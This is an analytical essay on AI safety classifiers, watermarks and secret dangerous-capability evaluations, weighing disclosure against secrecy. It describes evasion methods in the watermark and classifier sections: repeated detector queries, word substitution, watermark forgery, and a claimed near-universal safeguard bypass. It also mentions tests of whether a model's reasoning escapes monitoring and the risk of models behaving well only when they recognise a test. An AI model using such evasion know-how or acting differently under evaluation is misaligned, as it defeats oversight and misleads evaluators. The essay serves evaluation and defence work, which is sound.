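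Anthropic found the gap and disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report. To look for damage, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This review has the same limit as the 78% figure, because it could find only what Claude Sonnet 5 recognised as harmful.

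The gap was in contractor traffic, so the classifiers may have covered all customer traffic throughout. But Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report, which listed the classifiers among its protections, while the gap was open, and has since conceded that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic also believes the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems remain undetected. The company was mistaken about its own coverage for eleven months, and outsiders had no way to spot the error, since even a careful measurement of the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed it.

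### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear power, medicine or policy. It built the tool with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. After red-teaming Claude for a year, NNSA staff gave the company a list of warning signs, written to leave out anything too secret to share.

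The NNSA could not show Anthropic classified material, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic data. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic made changes in response to the agency's comments and repeated the process. Anthropic reported a detection rate of 94.8%, no false positives and an overall accuracy of 96.2%. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the remaining 5.2% of harmful conversations were classified as benign.

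Those three numbers imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. With no false positives, every error was a missed harmful prompt, and these misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. A test of 400 prompts, for example, would have included only 108 benign ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2.7% of benign prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of classifying all 108 correctly. "Zero false positives" is a much weaker result than it sounds, especially for a tool that will mostly see harmless conversations.

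In live use, during a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A model that summarises several flagged conversations together then identified them as harmless. Anthropic disclosed these errors, and also reported that the classifier had caught worrying prompts from some of its red-teamers, who were doing their normal work and did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no rates for either observation. It said that the classifier monitors "a percentage of Claude traffic" but did not give the percentage.

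The NNSA has expertise that no ordinary auditor could match, since much of what makes a nuclear question dangerous is secret. But it helped build the classifier, and it checked synthetic prompts, not real conversations. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, so that others could make similar arrangements with the NNSA. The public received an account of the method and the test figures.

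### gpt-oss-safeguard and OpenAI's internal tool

In October 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its classifier gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, so anyone can download and run it. Most classifiers learn a fixed set of rules from thousands of labelled examples, and changing the rules requires new examples and retraining. gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy along with the content and reasons about whether the content breaks it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, gives the example of a shop that wants to stop its customer-service bot from revealing how it decides on refunds, which the shop can do by editing the policy.

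OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model derives from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI trained the tool to apply policies, rewarding consistent judgements and teaching it to explain them. OpenAI uses it to change its rules in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. ChatGPT Images 2.0 also has a safety reasoning model among its protections. OpenAI says a monitor checks the text and images going into the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

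The release of gpt-oss-safeguard makes it credible that Safety Reasoner exists and works roughly as OpenAI describes. It shows much less about how well OpenAI protects its own products, because people who download the public model write their own policies and OpenAI has continued to improve the internal version. Either model may catch something the other misses.

The safety metrics in OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describe how the released model behaves as a chatbot, a use that OpenAI advises against. OpenAI ran those tests because it cannot stop people from using an open model that way. A business that wants to know how well the model enforces a refund policy can learn little from these metrics, but it can run the model on a few hundred of its own conversations and count the errors.

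Independent researchers can do the same on a larger scale. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents a benchmark that varies how harmful a text is and how hard its writer tried to disguise the harm. It found that the specialised detectors on the market underperformed. Researchers could add gpt-oss-safeguard to such a comparison now, but they would need Anthropic's cooperation to add self-assessment. Security experts disagree about how much publishing the weights also helps attackers.

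### OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse

OpenAI announced an image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on 16 November 2026. Platforms already recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but a fingerprint cannot match an image that nobody has reported before. The classifier estimates whether a new image shows abuse, and gives a separate signal if the image may be AI-generated. OpenAI does not publish the weights, so approved organisations send it images and get scores back.

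To qualify for the classifier, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hotline. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points out that many small companies have no system for doing this. ROOST is a non-profit that makes free safety software, and its review tool, Coop, provided such a system from the start. The classifier is also free.

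According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI also reported that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52 flags instead of 100 makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right. The change would be a real gain for reviewers, who would have to look at about half as many images. But the comparison is with OpenAI's earlier tool, so it does not measure how much abuse both tools miss.

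Three companies tried the classifier before launch. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. These results are not comparable because fal's figure is the share of flags that were correct, SafetyKit's is a detection rate for one type of image, and invideo AI's ban rate depends partly on how strict its rules are.

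OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that explains how a model was built, how it performed and where it fails. ROOST calls it the first for any CSAM classifier. Previously, buyers often lacked basic information. Some products are trained on real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator and so miss abuse where the child's face is out of view. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* found that a safety engineer typically could not tell which kind a vendor was selling.

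The most important figures in the card are unflattering. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. In every 1,000 such images, it would miss 387 of Black children and between 97 and 155 of the others. The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children and notes that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. A single overall detection rate would have hidden all of this. (One of the article's authors, Camille François, works at ROOST, so the praise in its title is not entirely disinterested, but the disparity is plain from the numbers.)

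Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers publish no such figures. A developer that discloses a weakness can therefore look worse than one that has the same weakness but doesn't disclose it. Outsiders can't easily run their own comparison, because possessing the test images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with NCMEC. In the classifier's card, OpenAI calls for a shared, independent benchmark.

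### The cases side by side

| Tool | Method | Published detection figures | False alarms | Test data | Outside testers | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Claude rates each conversation after replying | 78% overall, 94% of high-priority cases | 1% | Conversations flagged by a stronger classifier | None named | Anthropic |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Filters on requests and answers | Successful attacks cut from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38% of live traffic refused, later 0.05% | 10,000 synthetic prompts | Reward-seekers, then the public for a week | Anthropic |
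| Nuclear classifier | Classifier built from the NNSA's warning signs | 94.8% | None in the test, some in live use | Hundreds of synthetic prompts | The NNSA, which helped to build it | Anthropic; approach offered to other developers |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Model that applies a written policy | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Users can supply their own | Anyone | Anyone |
| CSAM image classifier | Image classifier trained with NCMEC's help | 61.3% to 90.3%, depending on racial group | 48% fewer flags than the earlier tool | Past cases and user uploads | fal, invideo AI, SafetyKit | Approved organisations |

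The detection figures can't be used to rank the tools, because the highest figure mostly reflects the easiest test. The nuclear classifier's 94.8% comes from prompts that its developer wrote to be clearly harmful or clearly benign, while the CSAM classifier's 61.3% comes from real abuse images of the group it handled worst.

Access matters more than the size of the numbers. An approved platform can find out within weeks how often the CSAM classifier's flags on its uploads are correct, but not how much the classifier misses. Someone who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard can measure both for that model.

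### From flags to less harm

The evidence that these tools reduce harm consists mostly of individual cases. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found that a single business customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, and Anthropic passed the evidence to NCMEC. In September it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude's coding tool to automate investment scams.

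Without self-assessment, Anthropic would probably have discovered these users later or not at all, so the tool very likely did some good. It is unclear how much, because a scammer who loses one account may open another or switch to a model with no monitoring. Counts of detected abuse are a poor measure of the benefit, since they rise both when misuse increases and when detection improves. ROOST expects reports to child-protection hotlines to rise as more companies get good tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

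A developer could get closer to an answer by introducing a safeguard for some accounts before others and comparing what their users go on to do. OpenAI has moved toward this approach with the warnings it added to ChatGPT alongside the CSAM classifier. The warnings interrupt people who look for abuse material, direct them to help and pause their accounts for 24 hours. OpenAI designed them with advice from researchers who had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages.

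## Safety evaluations whose questions are secret

An evaluation can become worthless once its questions are public. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the web, which may include the questions, and a model that has learned the answers will do well on the test even if it lacks the ability the testers wanted to measure. By contrast, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enforces a refund policy just as well now that anyone can download it.

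Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes answers to a test's questions. Suppose a test has 60 questions and a model can work out half of them, so it should score 50%. If its training data included the answers to 20 of the questions, it gets those right along with half of the other 40, and scores 67%.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems rated at 31 minutes of difficulty about half the time without writing out any reasoning. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was under 4 minutes. The institute added that contamination might have inflated the estimate for Astra.

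Testers can avoid contamination by keeping all or part of a test secret. They have another reason to keep questions about weapons secret, since a detailed question about why a virus experiment failed, with a sample answer, could help someone carry out the experiment.

Keeping an evaluation's questions secret makes its scores more trustworthy in one respect but otherwise harder to check. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening by gene synthesis companies. The company acknowledged that the automatic grader might reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus. Outside biologists might have spotted these faults much earlier if they could have read the grading rules.

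### Secret biology tests in two system cards

The table shows three tests from the GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 cards. Gryphon Scientific is a biosecurity consultancy, Dyno Therapeutics designs gene therapies, and SecureBio is a non-profit that tests models for biological risk.

| Test | Content | Who wrote it | Human comparison | Threshold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (Astra) | 60 multiple-choice questions | OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific | Consensus of experts | 80% | 63%, or 90% if refusals count as successes |
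| RNA sequence design (Mythos 5.1) | One task, eight attempts | Dyno Therapeutics, which also graded it | 57 people | 75th percentile of those people, then the best of them | Above the 75th percentile |
| Long-form virology (Mythos 5.1) | Two tasks | Anthropic with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | None reported with the result | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |

The first test covers knowledge that biologists pick up in the lab and rarely write down. Whether Astra passed depends on how one counts refusals. OpenAI trains its models to decline some dangerous questions, and a refusal does not reveal whether the model knew the answer. The two scores correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60 if refusals count as wrong and 54 if they count as correct, which implies that Astra declined 16 questions and got 6 wrong. In its own reports, SecureBio also gives scores that exclude refused questions.

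| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Score | Against the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 38 of 60, or 63% | Below |
| Left out | 38 of 44, or 86% | Above |
| Right answers | 54 of 60, or 90% | Above |

The 90% is an upper bound because refusals count as correct, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. To reach the threshold, Astra would have to answer correctly at least 10 of the 16 questions it declined. If it did as well on those as on the rest, it would get about 14 right and pass. If it guessed at random among the four options, it would get about 4 right and score 70% overall.

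OpenAI could settle the matter by giving the 16 questions to a version of Astra that was not trained to refuse. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on such a version of Mythos 5.1, although it was an earlier snapshot and still refused occasionally. The answer would matter to anyone tracking progress from one model to the next, because OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of its adjusted scores mostly to safety training, not to greater ability. It would not change OpenAI's decision, because the company already treats Astra as highly capable in biology and applies the matching safeguards.

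The choice of threshold could also change the result. On two other tests in the same card, OpenAI set the threshold at the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile. On the Gryphon test, it pooled the experts by taking their most common answer to each question, and these answers were right 80% of the time. Pooling tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so this is probably the harder standard, and 63% might have been enough to match a strong individual expert. The test also has only 60 questions, so chance alone could move a score of 63% by about 12 points either way.

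The important question about the RNA task is how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's ability. Participants get measurements for some RNA sequences, predict them for others and design new sequences that should score highly. Dyno told its human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimates that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, partly because a million tokens cost $50 while a specialist researcher earns $150 to $250 an hour.

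Anthropic published some evidence that more resources help. In another version of the task, it gave Mythos 5.1 two million tokens, 24 hours and eight graded reports of earlier attempts by another model, and the results improved on every measure. Because all three changed at once, it is unclear how much the extra time and tokens contributed. The reviewers asked for scores at several amounts of compute. Those scores might show Mythos 5.1 beating the best human participant on average, which is Anthropic's second threshold. So far, only individual attempts have beaten that participant.

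The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. That conclusion is based mainly on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts who worked with the model, so a better RNA score would not overturn it.

Anthropic does not explain the 0.80 threshold where it reports its virology results, though it refers readers to earlier cards for details of the tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.01 above the threshold on one task. Developers can also set different thresholds for the same test. For SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic uses 22.1%, the average expert score, while OpenAI uses 31%. The difference has no effect here because both new models scored above 55%.

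### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a list of what developers should report about chemical and biological tests of the question-and-answer kind. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test is relevant to, and which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability
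- the number and format of the questions, and who wrote and graded them
- the version of the model, its safeguards, and the methods used to bring out its ability
- the scores, with their uncertainty
- the human baseline, or another point of comparison
- the conclusions, and what evidence would have overturned them

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. Information counts only if it is in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that readers would have to look up elsewhere. The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks while describing a badly designed test or a dangerous model.

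Developers can meet the standard without publishing hazardous material. One criterion is to provide a sample question with its answer, and McCaslin and colleagues show how to censor one. Their invented question asks for a way to enhance a trait of a pathogen, with the trait and the pathogen blacked out. Readers can still see that the answer is a protocol in several parts that runs to more than a thousand words, and that the question is of about average difficulty for the test. If even a censored version would be too dangerous, the developer can show the details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

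*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. For each report's best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

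No report met any of seven criteria, including those for a sample question, full details of how the testers brought out the model's ability, and a statement of what would have disproved the conclusions. The industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum, had already recommended one sample question per test, with hazardous details removed, in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025).

Two of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found would have changed how readers understood the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When the researchers added human scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (For one test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

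OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test in a format with a single correct option per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the new model seemed no better. SecureBio later tested both in its recommended format, where a model must pick out every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement.

Nobody appears to have published a full STREAM scoring of a 2026 system card. OpenAI has at least fixed the problem with the virology test. In the Astra card, it uses SecureBio's recommended format and explains that the threshold comes from a study of 36 virology experts.

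### Developers, independent testers and governments

A developer that holds a secret test can run it before anyone else has the model, with the safeguards off and as often as it likes. It also has a commercial interest in the result and decides what to publish. Results from different companies may not be comparable. Anthropic notes in its table of results for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, released in November 2026, that each developer's scores on CyScenarioBench, a test of hacking ability, come from different tasks. One developer's model could therefore score higher because its tasks were easier.

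An independent body can put the same questions to every company's models. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the filter for biological content switched off. The newer version scored 52% on the 322-question virology test, higher than every expert who had taken it. SecureBio reported how often the model refused on each test, and compared it with rival models. One rival, Claude Opus 4, had refused more than 90% of the questions on dangerous human pathogens, so its high score on the rest meant little.

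SecureBio publishes reports independently of the developers and follows principles that build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It still needs a developer's permission to test a model before release, and it helped build some of the tests that Anthropic runs in-house. Developers also do not always involve an outside evaluator. The reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card were highly concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's biological risks, although outsiders had examined other risks.

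A government institute has no product to sell and can draw on classified knowledge, as the NNSA did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. But it may get no more time to test than anyone else. The UK AI Security Institute completed four tests of how easily Astra's reasoning could escape monitoring, but could not finish those in which the model uses tools to work through long tasks. It warned that the short testing period had limited the depth of its analysis. OpenAI published the results and the warning in its system card.

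### The FrontierMath dispute

A secret test prevents contamination only if the AI developer cannot see it. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The news site Ars Technica reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them.

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the statements and solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, with a record score on FrontierMath. Epoch did not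 explain who could see the solutions until a dispute broke out in January 2025.

In a reply to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to be. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on them. But a company can gain an advantage without training on a test, for example by trying several versions of a model on it and releasing the one that does best. Readers who believed that no developer had the problems could not account for this.

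For the last 50 problems, OpenAI was to receive the statements but not the solutions. Epoch AI could then compare a model's scores on those problems and on the rest, and a large gap would suggest contamination. Epoch AI also promised to tell contributors and the public about sponsors and data access from the start. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* now lists grants with dates and amounts, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. Ownership did not change, and Epoch AI still needed OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned questions and answers with anyone else.

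By September 2026, Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had also helped solve long-open mathematical problems. That is stronger evidence of ability than any score on a commissioned test, because nobody had answers that could leak.

### Petri and Inspect

Some developers and institutes release the software for running evaluations and keep only the questions private. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools, records what it does and scores the outcome. Anyone can read the code and look for faults, but users supply their own tasks. SecureBio used Inspect for its tests of models working as agents, so outsiders can examine the software behind its scores without seeing the dangerous tasks.

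Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests behaviour instead of knowledge. One model, the auditor, plays a user and invents the surroundings, such as a company's email system, while the model under test responds. Another model reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception or flattery. Anthropic published more than a hundred sample scenarios with the tool, and anyone can add new ones by describing a situation in ordinary language.

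A researcher can use Petri to look for bad behaviour in any publicly available model, but would need the same scenarios and the same version of the model to repeat the audits in Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it has vetted, and outsiders generally cannot get the versions it tests during training.

Petri's published scenarios can also leak into training data. A model might then recognise a scenario and behave well only for the test, which would be harder to notice than a memorised answer. Researchers can avoid this by writing new scenarios, but they have to keep them private for as long as they want to use them.

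## Reasons for withholding a tool, and what others lose

Contamination is a good reason for testers to keep their questions private. Detectors and safeguards don't stop working just because people have read about them, so developers need other reasons to withhold them. The five main reasons are that people will evade the tool, its errors will hurt innocent people, people could learn from it the material it is meant to block, firms will rely on it too much, and the developer will lose money or customers by releasing it. Most of these reasons justify withholding something, but usually less than developers withhold.

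### Evasion

The case for keeping a detector private because of evasion rests on three premises:

1. Anyone who can query the detector can edit a text and check it repeatedly until the detector stops flagging it.
2. Without the detector, most of these people would fail.
3. Their success would do more harm than honest users' access would do good.

People who can query a detector repeatedly can find fakes that it misses. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) considers a detector of fake images or video that is 99.9% accurate. Someone who submits slightly altered versions of the same fake will get one through after about 1,000 attempts on average. Capping queries helps a lot. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, someone limited to 10 attempts succeeds about 1% of the time, and someone limited to 100 succeeds about 10% of the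 time. The cap has to apply to each person, though, because someone with 50 accounts would otherwise get 50 times as many attempts.

The second premise is much weaker for text. OpenAI's own figures, which Rijo reported, imply that someone without access to the detector can make about five in six watermarked passages escape detection by replacing a quarter of the words.

Milis and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, measured how much a detector adds to what evaders can already do. They simulated attackers with different levels of access and set the detector to flag one unmarked text in a thousand. These are their results for Aaronson's watermarking scheme with a single key:

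| What the attackers could see | Watermark removed by rewording the text | Watermark removed by changing 10% of words | Watermark forged on human text by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| A yes or no for the whole text | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for every word | 99.9% | 72.2% | 56.3% |

Detailed scores help evaders far more than a yes-or-no answer, which helps a little, mainly by letting them know when to stop. The last column is the most worrying, because someone who can forge a watermark could get a classmate accused of cheating or discredit a genuine document. Developers therefore have a strong reason to hide the scores but a fairly weak one to hide the verdict. The researchers did not test textGrain, but I would be surprised if its verdicts revealed much more.

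OpenAI already accepts this risk for images and audio. Its public checker takes automated queries from outside software, which would help a patient evader.

Kerckhoffs's principle is the usual test for this kind of secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Enemies tend to learn the method eventually, and an army can replace a key more easily than a whole system. By this standard, developers have no good reason to hide how a watermark works, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all published their methods.

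The principle does not settle whether the public should be able to query the detector, because each query uses the key without revealing it. Digital signatures can withstand public queries because changing one character makes a signature invalid, and the result does not show how to repair it. A watermark has to survive a few changed words, so its score falls gradually as someone edits the text, and a person who can see the score can keep making edits that lower it. According to Milis and colleagues, nobody has yet built a text watermark that is fast, hard to remove, and as safe to check publicly as a signature.

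A classifier has no separate key to keep secret, so its developer has to protect the whole model. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that fraud prevention has often depended on a period of obscurity, and that people who publish ways to evade a detector can do harm even with good intentions. That is a fair reply to Kerckhoffs, but this kind of obscurity protects the tool less as it is used.

Developers also have options between releasing a detector and keeping it private. A developer can run the detector on its own servers, give each outside organisation a fixed number of queries and cut off anyone who abuses them. Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark instead. The model uses one of two keys at random for each word, and the developer publishes a detector for only one of them. Someone who edits a text to fool the public detector leaves the other half of the signal mostly unchanged,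 and the mismatch reveals the tampering. In their tests, the strongest forgery method worked on almost every text, but the developer's private check caught most of the forgeries. However, the public detector needs longer passages because it can use only part of the signal.

### Harm from errors

Every detector makes mistakes, so a public one will hurt some innocent people if teachers and employers treat a flag as proof and the accused have no good way to show their innocence. OpenAI gave this reason in 2024. Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes an OpenAI survey in which 69% of ChatGPT users believed that cheating detection technology would lead to false accusations.

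OpenAI also feared that watermarking would affect some groups more than others, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it*. A detector that judges style may mistake the plain English of someone writing in a second language for AI writing. A watermark detector ignores style, so it has no obvious reason to make that mistake. But non-native speakers rely more on AI for help with their writing, as Nemecek and colleagues note, so a watermark detector would correctly flag their work more often. A pupil who had ChatGPT translate an essay would be flagged, even though they might have done all the thinking themselves.

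Rules on how schools use the detector would help that pupil, though better accuracy would not. A school could agree to ask flagged pupils how they worked, and never to punish anyone on the basis of a flag alone. OpenAI could make this agreement a condition of access and withdraw the detector from schools that break it. It could not enforce such rules if anyone could use the tool on the open web, so the risk of misuse is a better argument for restricting access than for denying it to schools altogether.

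The best objection to withholding a detector is that it does not stop teachers from accusing students of using AI. Teachers can still buy another company's detector or rely on suspicion, and either may be less reliable. OpenAI could reply that teachers may put more trust in a flag from the company that made the model, and so stop looking for other evidence. That is plausible, but a stricter threshold would make wrong flags rarer. At the false-positive rate of 0.0025% that Dao and colleagues proposed, a school that checks 1,000 human-written essays a year would wrongly flag about one every 40 years instead of ten a year, though the detector would also miss more short AI-written passages.

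In October 2026 OpenAI wrote that views on the benefits and responsible uses of text watermarking "are still developing". Error rates for different languages and groups of users would inform those views, but Nemecek and colleagues found that no developer had published any for a watermark in use.

### Dual use

A tool is dual-use if people can use it for harm as well as good. The worry about a safety classifier is that it must have learned what dangerous material looks like, and someone with a copy could extract some of that knowledge.

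The concern about releasing detectors is well founded for fake images and video. One of the main ways to train an image generator is to have it compete against a detector until the detector fails. Leibowicz and colleagues describe a scenario in which a researcher uses every publicly available detector to train a generator that defeats them all, and amateurs can then use it through a free video editor without understanding how it works.

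The case for withholding a text classifier depends on what the developer would release. Training data can include detailed harmful examples, which is a strong reason to keep it private. The weights are usually less dangerous, because a classifier that recognises a discussion of nerve agents cannot write instructions for making them. But offenders can still use a classifier to learn what it misses. This is a good reason for OpenAI to limit its CSAM classifier to approved organisations, even though they receive only scores.

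Developers can often remove the dangerous part and share the rest. In 2026, Anthropic gave outside researchers summaries of how people use Claude, including many kinds of misuse. It altered or removed only the categories that described how users had bypassed its safeguards. These made up less than 5% of the categories in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which ones it had changed and why.

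The case for withholding a tool also depends on how much its release would add to what people can already do. Clio, the Anthropic tool that produced those summaries, could help a government monitor its citizens' conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) defended publishing Clio's method partly on the ground that other companies and researchers already had similar techniques. A developer that withholds a tool as dual-use should be able to explain why the same reasoning does not apply.

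### False security and the dispute over open classifiers

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 drew a different criticism, that a business might install the free classifier and believe itself protected while attackers study the same file to find inputs that get past it. David Krueger, who teaches AI safety at the Mila research institute, told Nolan that releasing such models "can help attackers as well as defenders". Attackers who have the weights can test hundreds of thousands of prompts unnoticed on their own computers. Prompts that get past the classifier sometimes work on closed models too, so companies that never installed it could also be harmed.

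Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, thought the release was useful anyway. He said his group had come across a method, without looking for one, that got past all the major developers' safeguards around 95% of the time. If determined attackers succeed regardless, an open classifier can at least stop the less determined. He gave no details of the method, so the 95% figure is weak evidence, but it suggests that secrecy had not made the major developers' safeguards very secure. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected "short-term pain", followed by defences that are hard to get round because so many people have tested them.

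The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Krueger warned about a drawback of openness, and Nolan reports that experts thought the risk was probably worth taking. Closed tools don't prevent false confidence either. Anthropic wrongly believed for eleven months that its biological weapons classifiers covered all the traffic that mattered, and a business that rents a closed classifier cannot inspect it for weak points. A business therefore has reason to attack its own classifier before relying on it, which is easier when it has the weights.

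John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, it risks "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". Businesses write their own policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, which partly addresses his concern, but OpenAI's training still influences how the model interprets those policies.

### Cost and competition

Willison argues that watermarking achieves little and puts the company that does it at a commercial disadvantage, because several companies offer highly capable models and a student who is determined to cheat can choose one that leaves no mark. The survey of ChatGPT users supports him, since nearly 30% expected to use ChatGPT less if only OpenAI marked its text.

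Suppose two developers have 100 users each, and 30 users switch whenever only one of them marks its text. A developer that marks alone drops to 70 users while its rival grows to 130, and about two-thirds of all users now produce unmarked text. If both mark, each keeps its 100 users and all the text is marked. Each would rather not go first, although neither would lose anything if they moved together. (Real users might also give up chatbots or run a model of their own.)

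In a situation like this, a commercial reason can be legitimate, because the developer's sacrifice would benefit the public very little. But it is also a reason for a common rule, and the EU now has one. Nemecek and colleagues count about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content by August 2026. The code commits them to providing detection systems. Fear of losing users to a rival that doesn't mark its content is now a much weaker excuse in Europe than it was in 2024, though the business press reported that some Claude users cancelled their subscriptions in protest at Claude's watermark.

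According to The Decoder, OpenAI decided in June 2024 to look into less controversial alternatives to its watermark. It also wanted a plan by that autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation.

Competition can also push a developer to release a tool. Nolan reports that some people saw OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-safeguard as an attempt to weaken Anthropic's appeal to business customers, who associated Claude with stronger safeguards. At the time, Anthropic had 32% of the business market for language models by usage and OpenAI had 25%, according to the investment firm Menlo Ventures.

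Protecting trade secrets is a more lasting reason to withhold a tool. A rival could copy a classifier from its weights, and data on how people use a chatbot could reveal a company's customer base. Tamkin and colleagues give the latter as one reason developers don't share such data. Neither concern justifies hiding error rates. A school using a detector needs to know if it misses a fifth of short passages, and a rival would gain almost nothing from that figure.

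Computing costs are often a poor excuse for withholding a tool. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running Clio on 100,000 conversations at $48.81. Staff time is a stronger reason, since Anthropic found it slow and resource-intensive to support just three outside research groups. A developer can reasonably limit how many outsiders it helps at once, provided it admits that staff time is the reason and doesn't present the limit as a safety measure.

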